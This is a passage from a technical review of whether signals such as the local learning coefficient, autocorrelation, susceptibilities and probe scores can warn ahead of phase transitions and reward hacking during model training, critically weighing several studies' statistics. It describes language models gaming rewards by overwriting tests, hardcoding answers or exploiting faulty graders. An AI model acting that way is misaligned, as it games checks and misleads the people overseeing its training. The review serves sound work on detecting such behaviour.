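estimated LLC = ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

As long as nβh is much larger than γ, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate stays near ½. The sampler moves further in a flatter direction, but the loss rises less with distance, and the two effects cancel, much as they do for the training loss. The estimate falls substantially only when nβh comes close to γ. By contrast, if the gradient noise is constant, the variance of w during training grows as 1/h from the start.

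The table uses nβ = 1,000 and two tether strengths.

| Curvature h | Variance of w in training, relative to h = 1 | Estimated LLC, γ = 1 | Estimated LLC, γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.495 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.455 | 0.024 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.002 |

With the weak tether, a hundredfold fall in curvature multiplies the variance by 100 but lowers the estimate by less than a tenth. With the strong tether, the estimate falls much sooner and is then close to nβh/(2γ), which is the curvature times a constant. A strong tether might therefore make the estimate more useful as a warning, but only by turning it into a measurement of curvature, which engineers can get with less computation in other ways.

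If the loss along a direction is exactly w⁴ and the tether is negligible, the average of nβw⁴ is ¼ for any nβ. So even if one direction loses all its curvature, the estimate may fall by only ¼.

### A transition that needs no slowing down

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which has its own explanation of sudden change. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives every possible set of weights a probability that depends on how well they fit the data so far.

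Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the regret G, the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable. After n rollouts, the region around a solution with regret G and LLC λ has a free energy of about

nG + λ ln n,

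and the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises poor performance and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows faster than ln n, performance matters more and more as the data accumulate.

Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that performs better. Let δG be the difference in regret and δλ the difference in LLC. The simple solution has the lower free energy until nδG = δλ ln n, so the two exchange dominance at

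n/ln n = δλ/δG.

With δλ = 98, which is about the difference between two of the policies described below, and an illustrative δG of 0.05, the ratio δλ/δG is 1,960 and the crossover is at n ≈ 19,000. At n = 10,000, extra regret raises the simple solution's free energy by 500 units, but its simplicity lowers it by 903. At n = 40,000, the increase is 2,000 and the reduction is only 1,038. The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. Over roughly 450 rollouts around the crossover, the odds go from about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to about 20,000 to 1 against it.

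Neither solution has to flatten before the switch. The landscape around the simple solution and its LLC are the same at n = 19,000 as at n = 10,000. If anything, the idealised learner's fluctuations around that solution shrink as the data accumulate. This account therefore predicts a sudden transition with no critical slowing down. One could calculate when the switch would come from the regret and LLC of both solutions, but that requires measuring a solution the network hasn't reached yet.

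The calculation also doesn't directly predict a training step, since n counts the data that an idealised learner has taken in. Elliott and colleagues suggest matching n to the total number of rollouts, but they leave the exact relation to gradient descent as an open problem. At 1,024 rollouts per step, the transition in the example would come at step 19, but this is not a forecast. A real network can also stay at the simple solution long after the complex one has become preferable, because it moves in small steps and has to find a path between them.

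If the second solution is both simpler and better, the formula gives no crossover, because the Bayesian learner prefers that solution from the beginning. An easy exploit with a high proxy reward could be such a case, and its late onset would then depend entirely on when the policy finds it.

### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a small gridworld. A mouse starts at a random position on an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted for every step it takes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly.

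The policy usually stayed in one of three phases for a long time and moved between them quickly. The LLC estimates come from 25 runs that differed only in the random seed.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
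| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each transition while the regret fell, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the LLC tracks something real about the policy, but it doesn't show that the LLC rises before a transition. In phase 1, the estimates stayed fairly constant until the transition. Elliott and colleagues took six estimates per phase in each run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and didn't test whether the LLC begins to rise before the regret begins to fall.

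A test rejected the hypothesis that the local learning coefficient is a linear function of the regret (p = 0.0001). This doesn't show that the coefficient moves first, because a nonlinear function of the regret could still change at exactly the same time as the regret.

A single weakening direction would probably also be hard to detect. If a direction lost its entire contribution of ½ during phase 1, the total would fall from about 28.4 to 27.9, while the standard deviation of the estimates is 5.7. Part of that spread comes from differences between runs, so the estimates within one run might be less noisy, but the change would still be under 2%.

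In every run, the LLC also drifted downwards during phase 3, although the mouse was already behaving optimally. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. An alarm triggered by any sustained change in the LLC would have gone off in all of these runs, even though no new behaviour followed.

The study's most accurate estimate of timing came from two training settings, not the LLC. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of steps between phases 1 and 2, using the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. The formula was never off by more than 9.1%. It describes runs that had already finished, so it isn't a tested forecast either, but an LLC alarm would need to be more accurate than this simple benchmark.

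In an experiment closer to what a warning system needs, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 perform equally well in those episodes, so regret can't be used to tell them apart. The LLC still often spiked or changed slope when the policy moved from phase 2 to phase 3. It can therefore reflect a change that affects behaviour only in other situations. However, these estimates were much noisier than the main ones, and the spike coincided with the transition rather than preceding it.

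### Stages in transformers

The best-known evidence from language models comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a language model with about 3 million weights and a transformer with about 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve.

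Most of these stages matched a recognisable change in the network. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences. In the next two stages, it formed previous-token heads and then induction heads. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. In the smaller transformer, statistics based on the curvature of the loss didn't show the same clear boundaries, so the LLC seems to provide information that they don't.

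The LLC has two drawbacks as a warning signal. First, it rose in some stages and fell in others, so there is no single direction of change to watch for. Second, Hoogland and colleagues located the plateaus after smoothing the curve for the whole run. An engineer in the middle of training has only the curve up to that point and can't tell a plateau from a brief pause until the LLC has moved again.

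The order of the stages is more promising. Previous-token heads form before the model can copy, and Howe used them to forecast copying, so a change in the LLC during that earlier stage might also precede the new ability. Researchers could notice the change without knowing about previous-token heads. But Hoogland and colleagues didn't test whether the LLC gives this warning, and a change in the LLC alone wouldn't show which ability was coming. The title of their 2025 journal version joins degeneracy and development with "and", which fits the evidence better than the 2024 title, where degeneracy is "driving" development.

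*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a transition that looks more like reward hacking. Each input sequence contained examples of a linear rule, and the network had to predict the next value. The training rules came from a fixed set. The network could use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new rules, or memorise the set, which gives a lower loss on the training rules but a higher loss on new ones.

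For sets of intermediate size, the network first approached the general method and then shifted to the memorised rules. Its loss on new rules fell and then rose again, much as a true reward can peak while the proxy reward keeps improving. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off between loss and complexity. The general method comes first because it is simpler, and the more complex specialised solution replaces it later because it has lower loss. Their LLC estimates supported this explanation.

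The theory explains the order of events, which critical slowing down doesn't do for these networks, but it doesn't predict when the turning point will come. Carroll and colleagues identified that point in hindsight, as the training step with the lowest loss on new rules.

### What susceptibilities add

The LLC is one number for a whole network, so it can't show which part is changing or which inputs are involved. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same gridworld, addresses this with susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how much the complexity of one component, such as a single layer, changes when the training data shift slightly towards a particular kind of input, such as the mouse starting below the cheese.

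Calculating the susceptibility uses the same kind of sampler as estimating the LLC. For each sample, the analyst records how much the regret rises when only that component's weights differ from w*, and how much the shift in the data changes the regret. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these two quantities.

In phases 1 and 2, positions from which the mouse should go up or left had the largest susceptibilities. Susceptibilities for the other directions were close to zero, but became important during the move to phase 3, and two clusters of positions appeared early in that phase. Later the clusters merged and the susceptibilities shrank, while the policy stayed almost the same. The measure therefore detects internal reorganisation that isn't visible in behaviour. Elliott and colleagues also changed the training distribution and found that the positions that stood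 out in phase 1 helped cause the later transition from phase 2 to phase 3.

Susceptibilities might also pick up the flattening that the LLC misses. Suppose a shift in the data changes the curvature of one direction by a small fixed amount. In the one-direction model, the size of the susceptibility is then proportional to

h/(nβh + γ)².

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the susceptibility and the variance both grow almost tenfold as h falls from 1 to 0.1, while the LLC estimate falls by only 1%. The susceptibility gives this warning only if the shift affects the weakening direction. If the shift changes the curvature in proportion to h, the susceptibility stays nearly constant and gives no warning. Elliott and colleagues use susceptibilities to describe how the stages differ and report no lead times.

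### Already under way, or still to come?

Based on limited experience with toy models, some of the researchers who developed this approach have suggested that the LLC can show a transition under way before the loss or accuracy does. They weren't sure that it moves early enough to detect a new structure when it begins to form.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers have detected transitions in finished runs and matched them to known events. According to the survey, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens.

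The local learning coefficient (LLC) may move before performance does, but there is no good evidence that it moves before the transition itself. Performance often lags behind internal change, so a measure of the weights could well move first. But that would be early detection of a change that has already begun, like detecting an exploit from its growing share after its first success.

The gridworld would be a good place to test this, because its transitions are sharp, the regret is known exactly, and runs take little enough compute to repeat. A useful experiment would estimate the LLC at closely spaced steps around each transition, using only past data for any smoothing, and compare an alarm based on the LLC with one based on the regret.

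### Cost and reliability

Any such test would take a lot of compute on larger models. In one experiment with an image classifier, Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC after every 1,000 training steps. Each estimate took 3,000 sampler steps with batches of 2,048 images, while training used batches of 512. Monitoring therefore processed 12 times as many images as training.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the sampler needs fresh rollouts from each altered policy. Elliott and colleagues ran five samplers for 6,000 steps each to get a single estimate in the gridworld. At 4,800 episodes per step, that took 144 million episodes. A language-model run with 1,024 rollouts per step produces only about half a million rollouts in 500 steps. An engineer who could generate 144 million rollouts would probably do better to search them for exploits, since even an exploit that occurs once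 in a million rollouts should appear more than a hundred times.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the volume of nearby weights that leave the network's outputs almost unchanged, which may take less compute than estimating the LLC. The method needs only a few samples, whereas the usual LLC sampler may need many passes through the data. Because it compares outputs instead of losses, it also works for networks that are far from a minimum.

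The usual estimator's accuracy is well established in only one realistic setting, deep linear networks. Mathematicians have derived the exact learning coefficient for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed well with it for networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues had to choose new sampler settings for each size, and some samplers still failed. For other networks the true value is unknown, so they recommend comparing estimates made under the same settings rather than relying on their absolute values. The sampler also has a bias that depends on its step size, and Elliott and colleagues list the size of that bias as an open problem.

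The most awkward problem for early warning is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum, while a network about to change may be near a saddle. In the earlier saddle example, where h = −0.1, the one-direction formula gives an estimated LLC of −½ at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200. With γ = 1, the tether is too weak to keep the sampler near the saddle, so the sampler moves downhill until something else in the landscape stops it.

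Researchers normally treat such results as errors. Lau and colleagues removed the rare negative and divergent estimates from their image experiments by hand, and Elliott and colleagues chose settings that keep the sampler from finding better policies than the one under study. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by making the tether strong enough. These precautions make sense for measuring complexity. In a warning system, however, the most useful signal might be that the sampler keeps finding better parameters, and the precautions would hide it.

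## Has any of these signals been shown to precede reward hacking?

Only one study reports that critical slowing down gave advance warning of reward hacking, and it is unclear whether its main results came from training or from a simulation. The evidence is better for measures designed around particular exploits, but these don't come from tipping-point theory, and they require someone to know the exploits in advance.

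### Autocorrelation in the hacking rate

The direct test is in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a self-published research report that compares four ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, and process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning. Hybrid supervision mixes the two, while adaptive supervision gives process rewards more weight on harder problems. The report has one series of hacking rates for each method at each of five levels of problem difficulty, or 20 in total.

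Chauhan removed the trend from each series, estimated AR(1) in a sliding window and raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 0.7. Chauhan's summary gives a precision of 100%, meaning that hacking followed every alarm, and lead times of 700 to 2,800 steps. The summary omits recall, the share of onsets that an alarm preceded, but Chauhan tabulates it separately, so the counts can be reconstructed.

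| Supervision | Series that hacked | Onset (step) | Onsets with a warning | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 of 5 | 1,100, 1,500 and 2,200 | 1 of 3 | 700 |
| Process | 1 of 5 | 8,000 | 1 of 1 | 2,600 |
| Hybrid | 3 of 5 | 2,500, 3,000 and 4,500 | 3 of 3 | 1,833 (average) |
| Adaptive | 1 of 5 | 5,000 | 1 of 1 | 2,800 |

The alarm preceded six of eight onsets. With so few cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from 35% to 97%. Both onsets it missed were under outcome supervision, at difficulty levels 3 and 5, though it did give warning at level 4. Level 5 was the most important to catch, because its hacking started earliest and reached 50.6%.

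No alarm sounded in the 12 series without hacking, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Eight of the 12 come from the two easiest levels, where the model never hacked under any kind of supervision, so there may have been little for the alarm to detect. The other four come from levels where the model did hack under some other kind of supervision. Taken alone, they allow a false-alarm rate of up to 53%. Both bounds are optimistic because they treat the series as independent, although difficulty levels within one run share the same weights.

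It is unclear whether these onsets come from actual training. Chauhan describes a 50-step run with a single seed as "real" training, but the onset table covers 10,000 steps. Compute wouldn't have ruled out longer runs, since another experiment in the report used about 96 GPU-hours for 24 runs of 3,000 steps, and at that rate four runs of 10,000 steps would take about 53 GPU-hours. But the report doesn't say that Chauhan ran them, and it includes no code or raw data for the onset table.

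The 24 runs also make the onset table harder to interpret. True accuracy in those runs began to fall after roughly 1,500 to 1,667 steps under all eight kinds of supervision that Chauhan tried, whereas the onset of hacking in the table varies by thousands of steps depending on the kind of supervision. These results don't contradict each other, because a fall in accuracy and a rise in hacking are different events.

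The figures that Chauhan does attribute to real training are for the variance of the reward, which was 0.177 under outcome supervision and 0.0018 under process supervision. Chauhan argues that the noisier reward leads the model towards shortcuts. However, any pass-or-fail reward with a 23% success rate has a variance of 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177, so the high value is not a sign that a tipping point is near.

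Even if the numbers are sound, the method needs a detector for the hacks it is meant to predict, because it calculates AR(1) from the hacking rate. Anyone with such a detector could also raise an alarm when the hacking rate reaches 1% or 2%. Chauhan doesn't report how much warning that would have given. Chauhan also doesn't state what hacking rate counts as onset, so an alarm 700 steps before onset may have come well after the first successful exploits.

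A growing hacking rate could trigger the alarm by itself. If detrending leaves a drift of about 5.3 times the noise's standard deviation across the window, AR(1) rises from 0 to 0.7. With 200 rollouts per measurement and about 2% of them hacking, the sampling error would be about one percentage point, so a leftover rise of roughly five points would be enough. The alarm would then be detecting the spread of the exploit rather than a loss of stability before it. Chauhan doesn't give the window length or the detrending method, so this explanation is hard to check.

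### Predicting which answers will get worse

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looks for warnings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained on human preferences supplies the proxy reward. The study uses small language models, about the size of GPT-2, and compares each model's answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. For each prompt, a transition from one checkpoint to the next counts as reward hacking if the proxy reward rises while the score from a stronger language model falls. This happened in 127 of 1,920 transitions (6.6%).

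Abahana then fitted a logistic regression to predict these transitions from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including both scores, answer length and repetition. This is a forecast because it uses no information from after the change. It reached an AUC of 0.821, with a recall of 78.9% and a precision of 16.7%. In a test set of 576 transitions, this means it caught 30 of 38 hacks and raised about 150 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 28%.

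But an answer getting worse is a much smaller event than an exploit taking over a policy, and many of these transitions may be chance fluctuations. Both scores changed in 448 of the 1,920 transitions. If they had moved independently, the proxy would have risen while the judge's score fell in about 115 cases, compared with the 127 that Abahana found.

Chance fluctuations would also explain part of the model's success. Its strongest predictor was a high judge score at the earlier checkpoint, and it was also more likely to predict a hack when the proxy reward was low. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the average at the next measurement, even if the policy hasn't changed in any important way.

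The test set is not very demanding either. Abahana split the transitions at random, and 38 of the 64 prompts produced more than one hacking transition, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Abahana acknowledges that the result doesn't show that the model transfers to new prompts or runs, and recommends it for "triage, not certification", such as choosing which answers to review first. The study didn't test variance over time or autocorrelation, so it provides no evidence about critical slowing down.

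### Variance that peaks during the change

In physics, a peak in fluctuations can mark a phase transition. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, found such peaks in a toy model they used to study how LLMs learn to reason. The toy model has to find a route through a random network from each question to its answer, and GRPO adjusts the probability of following each link. When the model masters a problem late in training, its accuracy on that problem jumps, and the variance in the length of its routes peaks at the same time.

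Hu and colleagues interpret this as the hallmark of a continuous phase transition. They also give a simpler reason for the peak, which is that old failing routes and new successful ones briefly coexist. That is enough to explain it. If a share p of attempts succeed, and successful and failing routes differ in length by d steps on average, the mixture adds

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. This is largest when half of the attempts succeed, and doesn't reach half of its maximum until p is about 15%. No stable state has to weaken. An engineer could also see the change more directly by tracking p.

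Researchers have measured variance during actual reward hacking in only one case, Prime Intellect's secret word. The variance followed the same pattern there, peaking when the word already appeared in 34% to 58% of outputs.

Prime Intellect also suggests watching for side effects of an exploit, which wouldn't require knowing what the exploit is. When its model learned to put "Tuesday" into stories about an ancient forest, "iron" became about 20 percentage points more common and "seven" about 12. The model seemed to be writing a different kind of story to make "Tuesday" fit. But rewarding "copper" changed the other words very little, because copper objects already suit a forest story. Prime Intellect doesn't report whether the side effects appeared before the rewarded word took over.

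### Measures designed for reward hacking

The strongest evidence of advance warning comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with three planted exploits and questioned it at each checkpoint about a fixed set of wrong programs that passed the faulty tests. Their PRIME score is the share of these programs for which the model recognised the error, expected the tests to accept the program and explained why. The score passed 35% at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25% of rollouts. It also added information beyond the current hacking rate. When hacking was below 5% but the score was high, the model hacked in 37% of rollouts 20 steps later. However, the 35% threshold is descriptive, and the questions cover only known exploits. A high score also doesn't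 mean that hacking will follow under a sound reward. When the team took a model that was already hacking and trained it on the true reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3% while the score stayed near 73%.

EleutherAI's importance-sampling estimates were far too low early in training, but their trend was more useful. The trend over just the first two or three checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded 10% of attempts from ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that hadn't trained on exploits, so knowing only which model a case came from would give an AUC of 0.90. The training was also supervised, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in reinforcement learning.

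Examining a model's activations adds little when the hack is obvious from the output. In a small arithmetic experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt because a faulty grader accepted it. A probe trained on the model's activations recognised hacked answers with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing each answer with the prompt caught every one. Before the model began writing, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance.

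### How often would an alarm be right?

The value of an alarm depends on how common reward hacking is. Suppose an alarm sounds in 75% of runs that will hack, which was the overall recall in Chauhan's tables, and in 5% of runs that won't. If 5% of runs hack, 1,000 runs include 50 that hack and 950 that don't. On average, the alarm sounds correctly in 37.5 runs and falsely in 47.5, so 44% of alarms are correct. If half of all runs hack, 94% of alarms are correct.

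| Share of runs that hack | Alarms that are right, at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms | At 22% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 44% | 15% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% | 46% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 77% |

The last column uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with Chauhan's 12 series without hacking. At that rate, about six in seven alarms would be false in a setting where hacking is rare. Chauhan reports 100% precision, but on a set in which 40% of the series contained hacking, so that figure may not hold in ordinary training runs.

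Checking several series in each run makes false alarms more common. If an engineer monitors five difficulty levels, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 23% of harmless runs will produce at least one.

An alarm that is right 44% of the time could still justify reading a few hundred more rollouts, though perhaps not abandoning an expensive run. The absence of an alarm is only partly reassuring. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a run without an alarm has a 1.4% chance of hacking if 5% of runs hack, and a 21% chance if half do.

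### What a fair test would require

The test would need many runs with the same settings, so that differences in settings couldn't explain a signal's success. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the kind of runs that would make a good test set. It studies models that learn from their own assessment of their answers, without a check on whether the answers are correct. When the number of training problems is above a threshold, the model's self-assessed reward rises to its maximum while its accuracy falls to chance, because it gives the same answer to every problem. Near the threshold, some runs collapse and others don't, although they differ only in sampling noise.

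Researchers could try the usual signals on existing data first. Deng and colleagues recorded rollouts, rewards and detected hacks at every step of their 325 runs, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours, and they plan to release the data. Anyone could then calculate the variance and autocorrelation of the hacking rate without training a model. But the records don't include a full history of the weights, so signals based on them would need new runs.

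They also all come from environments with a loophole. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods for preventing reward hacking, includes training without the loophole as a baseline, and a test of warning signals needs the same control. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 5% would take 59 runs without the loophole, or about 1,600 GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as Deng and colleagues' average run.

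A run with a loophole is identical to the same run without it until an exploit first earns a reward, so any earlier warning would appear in both. Runs that contain a loophole but never exploit it are therefore also needed to show whether a signal can distinguish a policy that is likely to find an exploit from one that isn't.

The signals should be compared with simple alternatives at the same false-alarm rate. The most obvious alternative is an alarm that sounds when 1% of rollouts hack, which gave 92 steps of warning in the exploit-share example. Another is to predict the usual onset step for the recipe, either from earlier runs or with SimHack. A rise in autocorrelation is useful only if it gives earlier or more reliable warning than these alternatives.

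Researchers should also test the signals on an exploit that was not used to choose the variables or thresholds. As a first attempt, they could use Deng and colleagues' data to tune the alarm on runs where models overwrite the tests, then try it on runs where models hardcode the example answers. They would still need a detector to identify afterwards when the hacking began, but the alarm should not have access to it.

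Finally, every run should continue unchanged after an alarm. Chauhan proposes increasing process supervision as soon as AR(1) crosses the threshold. That might be sensible in practice, but if hacking then did not appear, nobody could tell whether the added supervision had prevented it or the alarm had been false.
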